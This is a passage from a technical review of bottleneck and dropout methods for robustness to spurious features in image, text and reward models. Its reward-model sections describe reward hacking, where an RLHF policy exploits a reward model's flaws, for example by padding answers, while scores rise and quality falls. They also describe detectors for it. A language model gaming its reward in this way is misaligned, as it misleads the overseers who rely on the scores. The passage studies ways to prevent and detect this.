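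Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, used this kind of test to evaluate the conditional entropy bottleneck, or CEB. VIB penalises all the information that Z retains about the picture, while CEB penalises only I(Z;X|Y), the part that the label doesn't account for. With perfect optimisation the two objectives have the same solutions, but CEB gives a tighter bound. In its simplest form, the network computes a vector f(x) for each picture and adds normal noise with variance 1 to every coordinate, and the loss includes a penalty proportional to the squared distance between f(x) and a learned average for the class. This penalty pulls the vectors for all cow pictures towards the same average, whether the cow stands on grass or on sand, but that average can still mostly represent grass.

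Fischer and Alemi set the strength of the penalty with a number ρ, where a lower ρ means more compression. In the ordinary bottleneck objective, ρ = 5 corresponds to a β of about 0.007 and ρ = 0 to a β of 0.5. They tested networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with the same 15 corruptions and measured corruption error, which is a network's error as a percentage of a reference network's. The corruption error was 61.2 with ρ = 5 and 52.0 with ρ = 0, so stronger compression reduced it by about 15%.

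The training images already included changes in brightness and contrast, two of the 15 corruptions. As Fischer and Alemi say, this makes the results unsuitable for comparison with other papers, but it affects both networks equally. Too much compression stopped some networks from learning anything. In a separate series of 25 CIFAR-10 networks, every network with ρ below 1 ended at chance accuracy, and Fischer and Alemi found that only larger networks could be trained at such values.

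*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) has a similar comparison on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers later collected to resemble the original CIFAR-10 test set. The network with ρ = 0 was right 93.6% of the time and the one with ρ = 5 was right 91.9% of the time, a difference of 1.7 points, compared with 0.4 points on the original test set (97.5% and 97.1%). Both comparisons are between a strong bottleneck and a weak one, and neither includes the same network without a bottleneck.

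In the ImageNet study, Fischer and Alemi trained six ordinary networks for comparison, which varied in depth, width and data augmentation, and 80 networks with CEB at ten values of ρ. They report that CEB made the networks more robust on ImageNet-C. They chose ρ by accuracy on clean pictures and used robustness only to break ties, in favor of the lower ρ. This avoids the problem with Colored MNIST, where compression looked useful mainly when the experimenters tuned it on data from the test distribution. When the shift consists of nuisances, clean accuracy and robustness needn't conflict, so researchers can find a good setting with ordinary validation.

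They also report an improvement on ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs that ordinary ImageNet networks tend to misclassify, partly because some contain textures common in the wrong class. Such textures are spurious features, so this result is closer to the cow-on-the-beach problem. But networks misclassify these photographs for many reasons, and the improvement could come from addressing any of them.

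### Masks that choose what to drop

Ordinary dropout removes units without regard to what they represent, and several methods for unfamiliar environments try to improve on this. *PLACE dropout* (2021) picks a random layer at each training step, drops whole channels in it (a channel is the map of one feature across the picture), and raises the dropout rate during training. Dropping whole channels avoids the problem of neighboring values in a map duplicating one another. The method still chooses channels at random, and the paper presents it as a stronger defence against overfitting to the training environments.

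In *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization*, Pei, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose Hierarchical Causal Dropout, a method that learns which channels to suppress. For each picture, a small network multiplies every channel by a value between 0 and 1, and then ordinary dropout is applied at a rate of 0.2. Besides the usual term, the loss has five others that reward low mask values, little information about the environment, much information about the class, and representations that stay the same when the method swaps the visual style of two pictures.

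They tested it on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumors in tissue images from hospitals outside the training set, and on iWildCam, which contains photos of animals from 323 camera sites. They combined each of three ways of learning features with four training methods, including IRM.

| Features from | Camelyon17, range over four methods | iWildCam, range over four methods |
|---|---|---|
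| ERM | 71.6–76.1% | 28.5–28.8% |
| Bonsai | 64.8–76.4% | 25.8–27.6% |
| Hierarchical Causal Dropout | 84.3–86.6% | 31.1–33.1% |

A gain of about ten points on the hospital images is large for a natural shift. But the table has no row for plain ERM, although Pei and colleagues claim an improvement over it, and no rows that leave out one part of the method at a time. Swapping styles alone might explain much of the result on Camelyon17, since hospitals stain tissue differently and the differences are largely in color. They also trained their networks from scratch, so the results don't show what the method would add to a pretrained one.

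The mask may not do what the name suggests. Multiplying a channel by 0.01 doesn't remove its information, because in principle the next layer can multiply it by 100. The dropout that follows can't hide that information either, since dropout removes large and small values with the same probability. Only a mask of exactly zero would block the channel, and the function that computes the mask never outputs zero.

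The environment term can also penalise an accurate representation. It lowers I(Z;D), the information the representation carries about the environment, whereas IIB lowers I(Y;D|Z). Suppose tumors appear in 30% of one hospital's images and 70% of another's. A perfect representation, which contains only the diagnosis, still carries 0.12 bits of information about the hospital. The term therefore works against accuracy whenever class frequencies differ between environments, as they probably do across the 323 camera sites.

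Pei and colleagues describe the competing method Bonsai as tree-based, but the paper they cite for it, by Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, is about training networks to build up a rich set of features. Two of that paper's authors later found a simpler way to pursue the same aim.

### Fine-tuning with 90% dropout

In *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, Zhang and Bottou (2024) fine-tune a network already trained on ImageNet, meaning they continue training it on a smaller set of pictures for a new task. During fine-tuning, they drop 90% of the units in the last layer before the classifier. In the linear model, dropout's penalty is multiplied by 9 at this rate, compared with 1 at the usual rate of 50%.

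They apply dropout only to the last representation because their networks are residual. Each block in a residual network adds its output to a running total, and the last representation is the final total. Dropping one of its units removes every block's contribution to that unit at once.

Zhang and Bottou used four DomainBed datasets: VLCS, Office-Home, PACS and Terra Incognita. In each, they trained the network on three environments and tested it on the fourth. They tried six combinations of learning rate and weight decay, ran each three times, and chose among them using only held-out images from the training environments.

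They compare dropout with ensembles and weight averaging, two established ways of improving accuracy after a shift. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, while weight averaging combines their weights into a single network. The networks can be snapshots from one training run or the final networks from several runs. The figures in the table are for ResNet-50, except for the last row, which is for ViT-L-16, a vision transformer with about twelve times as many weights.

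| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weight averaging, one run | Ensemble, one run | Weight averaging, several runs | Ensemble, several runs | 90% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 78.3% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 78.8% | 79.1% | 80.1% |
| Office-Home | 71.4% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 73.6% |
| PACS | 87.3% | 86.9% | 87.3% | 87.0% | 87.1% | 88.5% |
| Terra Incognita | 51.0% | 53.1% | 52.3% | 52.0% | 52.5% | 53.9% |
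| Average | 72.0% | 72.9% | 72.9% | 72.3% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Average, ViT-L-16 | 70.5% | 70.6% | 70.5% | 70.4% | 70.5% | 71.4% |

With ResNet-50, dropout had the best result on every set. It beat ordinary fine-tuning by two percentage points on average. A gain of about that size looked unreliable for IIB, but this one is more consistent. On all four sets, at least three quarters of the dropout runs did better than at least three quarters of the runs with any other method, whatever the learning rate and weight decay. Adding the other methods to dropout helped little. Dropout alone averaged 74.0%, and the best combination with an ensemble or weight averaging reached 74.6%. A learning rate ten times higher in the last layer raised ordinary fine-tuning from 72.0% to 72.7%, but dropout only from 74.0% to about 74.3%.

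The comparison favours the 90% rate because "ordinary fine-tuning" here uses no dropout, whereas DomainBed's version of ERM could use a rate of 50%. Zhang and Bottou's averages over the four sets are 72.0% without dropout, 73.3% at a rate of 50%, 74.0% at 90% and 73.5% at 95%. Nearly two thirds of the gain at 90% therefore comes from using ordinary dropout, and raising the rate from 50% to 90% adds the other 0.7 points. The results change smoothly with the rate, so users don't have to tune it exactly. A rate of 95% was better than 90% only on VLCS.

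### Redundant features and minimal ones

Zhang and Bottou attribute the gain to features that ordinary training leaves out. Ordinary training keeps a feature only if it reduces the error beyond what the network's other features already achieve. If a hump already identifies every camel, the long neck brings no further improvement and the network may never use it. When dropout removes 90% of the units, the hump is usually missing too, so the neck becomes useful. Very high dropout in effect trains the classifier on many small random subsets of the features, and the classifier gives weight to a feature if it helps in some of them.

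Their example has several features that each predict the label perfectly in training. A network that relies on only one of them fails if that feature is missing later, unlike a network that uses them all.

The paper's example assumes that features go missing. It doesn't cover features that reverse, where the outcome is different. Suppose there are ten such features, all coded as −1 or 1, and heavy dropout gives them equal weight. If three are later stuck at zero, the other seven still give the right answer every time, whereas a network that picked one feature at random has a 30% chance of relying on a dead one. If six of the ten are spurious and reverse, they outvote the other four, and the network with equal weights is always wrong, while the network that picked one feature has a 40% chance of being right. When features can reverse, equal weights are therefore better than relying on one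 random feature only if most of the features are invariant.

This account is hard to reconcile with a minimal representation. Suppose the hump always identifies the camel, while the neck agrees with the label in only 90% of pictures because it is sometimes hidden. The amounts of information are the same as in the earlier example, where the background agreed with the label 90% of the time, so the bottleneck objective discards the neck too. If a new camera angle then hides the hump, the network has no other feature it can use to identify the camel.

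Discarding the background is desirable, but the objective treats a neck and a patch of grass identically if they match the label equally often. Minimality is therefore the right choice only if the redundant features are mostly spurious, and Zhang and Bottou's method is better if they are mostly invariant. Jeong and colleagues' objection to minimality also rests on uncertainty about which kind of feature is more common.

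(Exact copies are an exception. Ten features that always equal the label hold one bit between them, so a bottleneck has no reason to discard nine of them.)

Dropout and the bottleneck also differ after training. VIB's penalty makes the network keep less information about the input, whereas a network trained with dropout can spread its evidence over more units, all of which are active again when dropout is turned off. Zhang and Bottou's results are therefore evidence for one kind of noise rather than for compression.

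### The part played by pretraining

High dropout rates work only if the network already has good features. When Zhang and Bottou trained ResNet-50 on VLCS from scratch, the best dropout rate was about zero, and rates above 50% reduced accuracy on both the training environments and the new one. They conclude that heavy dropout makes it difficult to create features but not to use existing ones. Fine-tuning on a small dataset changes a network only slightly, so it is almost like fitting a linear model to existing features. The linear theory of dropout therefore applies better to fine-tuning than to training from scratch.

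This fits two results from earlier sections. Lengerich and colleagues found that dropout slows the learning of patterns that depend on several inputs together. A pretrained network has already combined many pixels into something like a hump detector, so dropout in the last layer can act on the hump as a single feature. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a network's features are often good enough even when its last layer uses the wrong ones.

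Zhang and Bottou also compared two ResNet-50 networks that had learned from the same ImageNet pictures. The first had plain training. The second had training with heavy data augmentation, which included blanking out rectangles and pasting pieces of one picture over another. For the first network, 90% dropout raised average accuracy from 70.0% to 70.6%. For the second, it raised it from 72.0% to 74.0%. (The caption to these results mentions weight averaging and a higher last-layer learning rate as well, but the figures for the second network are identical to those for dropout alone.)

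Better pretraining without dropout gained two points, and adding dropout to the better network gained another two. Zhang and Bottou take this as a sign that the second network has a richer set of features. The type of augmentation makes that plausible, since a network often trained on camels with the hump blanked out can reduce its error by learning to recognise the neck. If so, the redundant features come mainly from pretraining, and dropout stops fine-tuning from ignoring them.

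They expect larger benefits in large foundation models, which learn from far more varied data than ImageNet. The result for ViT-L-16 suggests that size alone won't produce these benefits. ViT-L-16 has twelve times as many weights as ResNet-50, but it gained only 0.9 points from dropout, compared with 2.0 for ResNet-50, and it gained nothing on Office-Home.

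## Tests in language models, reward models and reinforcement learning

Developers often adapt language models by fine-tuning, the setting in which heavy dropout helped image networks. Outside image recognition, models learn different shortcuts. A text classifier can pick up the habits of the people who wrote its training examples, a reward model can score longer answers higher, and a game-playing agent can memorise its training levels.

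### Fine-tuning a text classifier through a bottleneck

*Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2021) placed a VIB between BERT and its classifier. BERT is a pretrained language model that turns a text into a vector of 768 numbers. The bottleneck reduces this vector to a smaller set of noisy coordinates, and the classifier receives only those. The weight on compression grows in equal steps with each pass through the data and never exceeds 0.0025.

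The main test of spurious features uses natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The model can sometimes guess the label from the hypothesis alone, for example if writers often produce contradictions by adding "not". On SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, a BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis was right 62% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. These cues are spurious because a dataset with different writers may not share them.

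The paper's argument for compression resembles the first two-bit example from the theory. Anyone who understands both sentences can give the right label without the cues, so the cues are redundant. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also suppose that a model needs many superficial cues to match a few deeper features, so the cues would take more bits to store. That is plausible for the cues as a set, though a single word like "not" takes few bits.

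The models were trained on 6,000 examples from either SNLI or a similar dataset, MNLI, and tested on 15 inference datasets. With either training set, VIB beat plain fine-tuning on 13 of the 15. Its average gain was 5.5 points after training on SNLI and 3.8 points after training on MNLI, while a penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights gained about one point. These averages include the datasets used for training, where VIB gained only 1.3 points on SNLI and between 0.6 and 1.9 on the two versions of MNLI. VIB therefore helped more, on average, when the test data came from a different dataset than the training data.

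Some of this gain may come from tuning. The experimenters chose the settings separately for each test dataset, using labelled examples from that dataset, and this kind of choice inflated compression's results on Colored MNIST. They tuned the weight penalty the same way, but with 7 settings to choose from, compared with 22 for VIB. The comparison also leaves out dropout. Some test datasets have only two labels, so the experimenters had to merge two of the model's three answers. VIB gained 12.5 points on one of these datasets, SciTail, but a model can gain accuracy on such a dataset just by changing how often it answers "implies".

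Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also measured the spurious information directly. They gave each trained encoder only the hypotheses and used a probe to predict the label from its output. VIB brought the probe's accuracy close to chance, reducing it from 53.7% with ordinary BERT to 36.7% on SNLI's validation data, and from 44.7% to 36.4% on MNLI.

The models' behavior changed less than that. Both datasets have a "hard" subset of examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. A model that stopped relying on the cues should lose less accuracy on these examples.

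| Trained and tested on | Method | All examples | Hard examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | BERT | 80.5% | 65.7% | 14.8 points |
| SNLI | VIB | 81.8% | 68.4% | 13.5 points |
| MNLI | BERT | 72.7% | 59.7% | 13.0 points |
| MNLI | VIB | 74.7% | 61.2% | 13.5 points |

The difference shrank slightly on SNLI and grew slightly on MNLI. Hard examples may be difficult for other reasons too, which would keep the difference large. The probe may also have made the debiasing look more complete than it was. Its inputs were single noisy samples of the representation, whereas the finished model averages out much of the noise. These samples were also produced from hypotheses without a premise, which are unfamiliar inputs for an encoder trained on pairs.

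It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from noise. On three small datasets with no planned shift between training and test data, the researchers compared VIB with a version that had the same added layers but set β to 0, which removes the loss term that encourages noise. This version achieved between half and four fifths of VIB's gain over BERT, presumably because the narrow layer limits what the classifier can use. They didn't repeat the comparison on the out-of-domain tests.

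Dropout did worse on these small datasets. On RTE, an inference task with about 2,500 training examples, ordinary BERT scored 67.9%, BERT with added dropout 65.8% and VIB 70.5%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues suggest that adding noise without regard to relevance makes it harder to extract the right information from little data. They applied dropout to every layer, at rates from 0.25 to 0.85, whereas Zhang and Bottou applied it only to the last representation.

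### Dropout in language-model pretraining

Developers of large language models have mostly stopped using dropout in pretraining. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used a rate of 0.1, while the report on the later LLaMA models mentions no dropout. Developers need dropout less because so much text is available. *No Train No Gain* (2023) notes that even the largest models are typically trained on each piece of text at most once, which leaves little opportunity to overfit.

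In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether dropout helps when a language model is pretrained for a single epoch. They pretrained BERT and two Pythia models (160 million and 1.4 billion weights) with dropout rates up to 0.3. The models without dropout predicted text better. The Pythia models without it were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. After fine-tuning, BERT without dropout answered questions better, but its advantage on MNLI was marginal. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training, which other researchers had proposed to reduce underfitting, also gave worse results than using none.

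None of these tests reverses or removes a correlation, so they don't show whether dropout increases or reduces reliance on spurious features. The case for leaving out dropout is therefore about ordinary performance.

Liu and colleagues also tried to change individual facts in the trained BERT models. A method that edits weights succeeded more often on models trained without dropout, but a method that edits representations showed no significant difference. They hypothesise that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit can miss some of them. In the linear theory, such copies allowed a spurious feature to gain weight at the expense of an invariant one.

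The advice applies to single-pass pretraining. *No Train No Gain* describes dropout as effective when pretraining repeats its data, and *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had already proposed a dropout rate that starts at zero and rises with each repetition. Liu and colleagues turned dropout on for fine-tuning, where their models saw the same examples several times. Fine-tuning is therefore the more natural place to test whether dropout affects spurious features in current language models.

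### A bottleneck in the reward model

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which answer they prefer, and train the reward model so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the score and σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, called the policy, to produce answers with higher scores.

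The distribution shift in reinforcement learning is unusual because training itself causes it. The policy moves towards whatever the reward model scores too highly, including kinds of answer that were rare in the preference data. Eventually the scores may keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimisation.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, placed a VIB just before the score. The noisy representation has up to 128 coordinates, and a small network turns it into a single number. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

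−log σ(r(w) − r(l)) + β [KL(w) + KL(l)],

where each KL term is the usual VIB penalty for one answer. Miao and colleagues state their aim as reducing I(X;Z|Y), the information about the answers that the preference doesn't account for. The loss actually penalises an upper bound on all of I(X;Z), so it also charges for information that helps predict the preference.

In the first InfoRM experiments, a large reward model replaced the human judge and labelled pairs of answers, which were then used to train smaller reward models. With a standard reward model, the large model's score eventually fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, even when the experimenters had reversed 25% of the labels. InfoRM also stayed fairly stable when reinforcement learning used prompts from a different collection, whereas the standard model deteriorated.

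The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from its earlier behavior. It also helped the standard model, but weights above 0.001 reduced the final score, and InfoRM did better at every setting compared.

This simulation tracks over-optimisation directly, which is impossible with real people, but it doesn't identify the features that caused it. The label errors were random, so they didn't introduce a spurious feature. The simulated judge's scores also define what counts as good, so if it scores long answers higher, length isn't a spurious feature in this experiment.

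In experiments with real human preferences, Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare the policies' answers, showing it each pair in both orders. On prompts that test helpfulness, InfoRM won 49.0% of comparisons and lost 19.5% against a standard reward model with a KL penalty. Its lead was smaller over WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models. On a separate set of general instructions, InfoRM beat WARM only slightly more often than it lost (30.3% wins and 29.2% losses).

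### The follow-up on four language models

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extends these tests, but it isn't an independent check because it comes from the same six researchers. It adds a second method, IBL, which lowers the reward for answers whose representations are far from those of the answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning. The table shows wins and losses against a standard reward model with a KL penalty, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

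| Language model | InfoRM, helpfulness prompts | InfoRM, harmlessness prompts | InfoRM with IBL, harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4% to 9.9% | 34.9% to 28.4% | 42.8% to 16.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5% to 9.1% | 37.6% to 32.9% | 45.2% to 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% to 14.7% | 29.7% to 37.8% | 33.9% to 27.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1% to 12.1% | 25.1% to 27.3% | 42.1% to 18.8% |

The lead on helpfulness is large for all four models. On harmlessness, InfoRM alone lost more often than it won with Qwen2.5 and Llama3, although Miao and colleagues describe it as consistently better than existing reward-modelling approaches. They acknowledge that some reward hacking remains on the harmlessness prompts and introduced IBL partly to deal with it.

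The 2024 paper reported a much clearer win on harmlessness, 44.3% to 11.4%. The follow-up gives nearly identical figures for an easier setting, where reinforcement learning used two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt. Its main experiments use equal numbers of each.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the bottleneck, because the standard reward model was used with a KL penalty and InfoRM was not. Comparing the two reward models under the same penalty would be more informative, but the tables don't include that comparison.

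Tests of the reward model alone avoid this problem. On preference pairs like those in training, InfoRM and the standard model usually scored within half a point of each other. On RewardBench, which the paper treats as out-of-distribution, InfoRM gained 3.8 points with Llama2, 2.2 with Llama3, 2.1 with Mistral and 1.2 with Qwen2.5. The gain was smallest for the model that was initially most accurate, so it is uncertain how much a bottleneck would improve stronger models. These benchmarks measure whether a reward model prefers the right answer, so any reduced reliance on a spurious feature has to be inferred from the scores.

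### Detecting over-optimisation from the representation

Miao and colleagues noticed that answers which GPT-4 classed as over-optimised (too cautious, off the point or repetitive) tended to lie far from the policy's earlier answers in InfoRM's representation. They built an indicator on this, the Cluster Separation Index (CSI):

1. Collect the policy's current answers, compute InfoRM's representation of each, and group nearby ones into clusters.
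2. Find the centre of each cluster and its distance to the closest answer from before reinforcement learning.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, and add up the results.

If 100 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 100 × 0.5 = 50. If ten of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 8, the index rises to 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 8 = 125. In one run with a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared. A developer could stop training at such a jump.

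CSI measures drift, including the drift that training is meant to produce. It can also miss outliers that don't form a cluster. The published pseudocode treats every label from the clustering program as a cluster, but common versions of that program give all scattered points the same label. Scattered points on opposite sides of the old answers would then count as one cluster, with a centre close to those answers, and add almost nothing to the index.

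The 2025 paper replaces CSI with the share of answers that are statistical outliers. It identifies them by Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in each direction relative to how much earlier answers varied in that direction. For example, a difference of 1 counts as 10 in a direction where the standard deviation was 0.1. On one dataset, Mahalanobis distance separated hacked answers from normal ones, while Euclidean distance, which CSI uses, left a heavy overlap. This result weakens the case for CSI.

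The new indicator was lowest for policies trained with InfoRM, with or without IBL. This is weak evidence that IBL works, because IBL penalises the distance that the indicator is based on. GPT-4's comparisons of the answers are a better test.

### Is length a nuisance?

Miao and colleagues use length as their main example of information that a bottleneck should filter out. They argue that people prefer detail and that length itself is irrelevant. But length isn't a nuisance in preference data, because it isn't independent of the label. Detailed answers tend to be longer, so length predicts which answer people choose. It becomes a spurious feature during reinforcement learning, when the policy can add words without adding detail.

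The bound on nuisances therefore doesn't apply, and the effect of a bottleneck depends on why length predicts preference. If people judge by detail alone, length adds nothing once the reward model has recognised the detail, and compression should remove it. If length also sways people directly, it remains informative. Suppose two answers are equally detailed and people choose the longer one 70% of the time. Knowing which is longer takes one bit and reduces the uncertainty about the choice from 1 bit to 0.88. For such pairs, an ideal bottleneck keeps that bit whenever β is below about 0.12. Miao and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. (InfoRM encodes the two answers separately, which makes length more expensive to store and lowers the threshold.)

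Length poses the same difficulty for a reward model as color does in Colored MNIST with flipped labels. A bottleneck can't distinguish a preference that people would endorse from a habit they would reject, because both help predict their choices. Length is also easy to compute, while judging detail requires understanding the answer, so a reward model may learn length first.

On about a dozen datasets, policies trained with InfoRM wrote clearly shorter answers than policies trained with a standard reward model, and adding IBL shortened them further. This fits the claim that InfoRM removes length from its representation, but a policy might also write less because it changed less overall during training. It would be more direct to pad answers without changing their content and record how much each reward model's score rises. A probe could also test whether length can still be predicted from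 the representation among answers that people rate equally.

### Noise in agents that collect their own data

In reinforcement learning more generally, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and learns from the resulting rewards. Its observation corresponds to X, and the best action is the closest thing to a label. Regularisation seems useful because an agent trained on a few game levels can memorise them, but noise causes problems here that it doesn't cause in image classification.

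Unlike a classifier's mistakes, an agent's mistakes during training change what data it sees next. Suppose a level needs 20 correct jumps in a row. An agent that makes each jump with probability 0.99 finishes 82% of the time. If dropout in its policy lowers that probability to 0.95, it finishes only 36% of the time, so it collects far less experience of the later part of the level.

Noise can also distort the updates. Many methods weight a recorded action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the agent took it. If one random set of dropped units gives an action a probability of 0.9 when the agent takes it, and a different set gives it 0.6 during the update, the ratio is 0.67 even though no parameter has changed.

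*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (Igl, Ciosek and colleagues, 2019) introduces selective noise injection, which is designed to keep the regularising effect of noise while limiting its damage to the gradients. For example, an agent can act without noise and use noise only when it learns from the recorded actions. The policy that acted then differs from the noisy one that learns, but mixing in some noise-free updates would reduce this mismatch.

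They combined this with an information bottleneck, which they consider well suited to reinforcement learning because agents have little data early in training. They report that the combination significantly outperformed the best earlier methods, including on CoinRun, a platform game built to test agents on levels they haven't practised. The evidence is the performance of the combined method, to which noise placement and compression both contribute.

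New levels from the same generator mainly test for chance correlations, such as a background that happens to appear where jumping is rewarded in the training levels. A spurious correlation built into the generator would persist in the new levels. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every level, an agent that only runs right scores as well as one that looks for the coin, on both training and new levels. A bottleneck might even favour running right, because that rule needs less information from the screen.

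*Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested a larger change. It trained agents in a maze and on simulated control tasks, then altered the conditions. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a policy with a bottleneck still worked when physical parameters were more than ten times larger than in training, and it clearly beat the policy without one. The method raises β gradually so that the part of the network that chooses actions still receives useful gradients as the noise increases. The paper attributes the gain to less memorisation of the training observations. That explanation fits CartPole, where the right response to a tilting pole stays much the same as the physics changes, so the altered parameter acts like a nuisance variable that takes new values.
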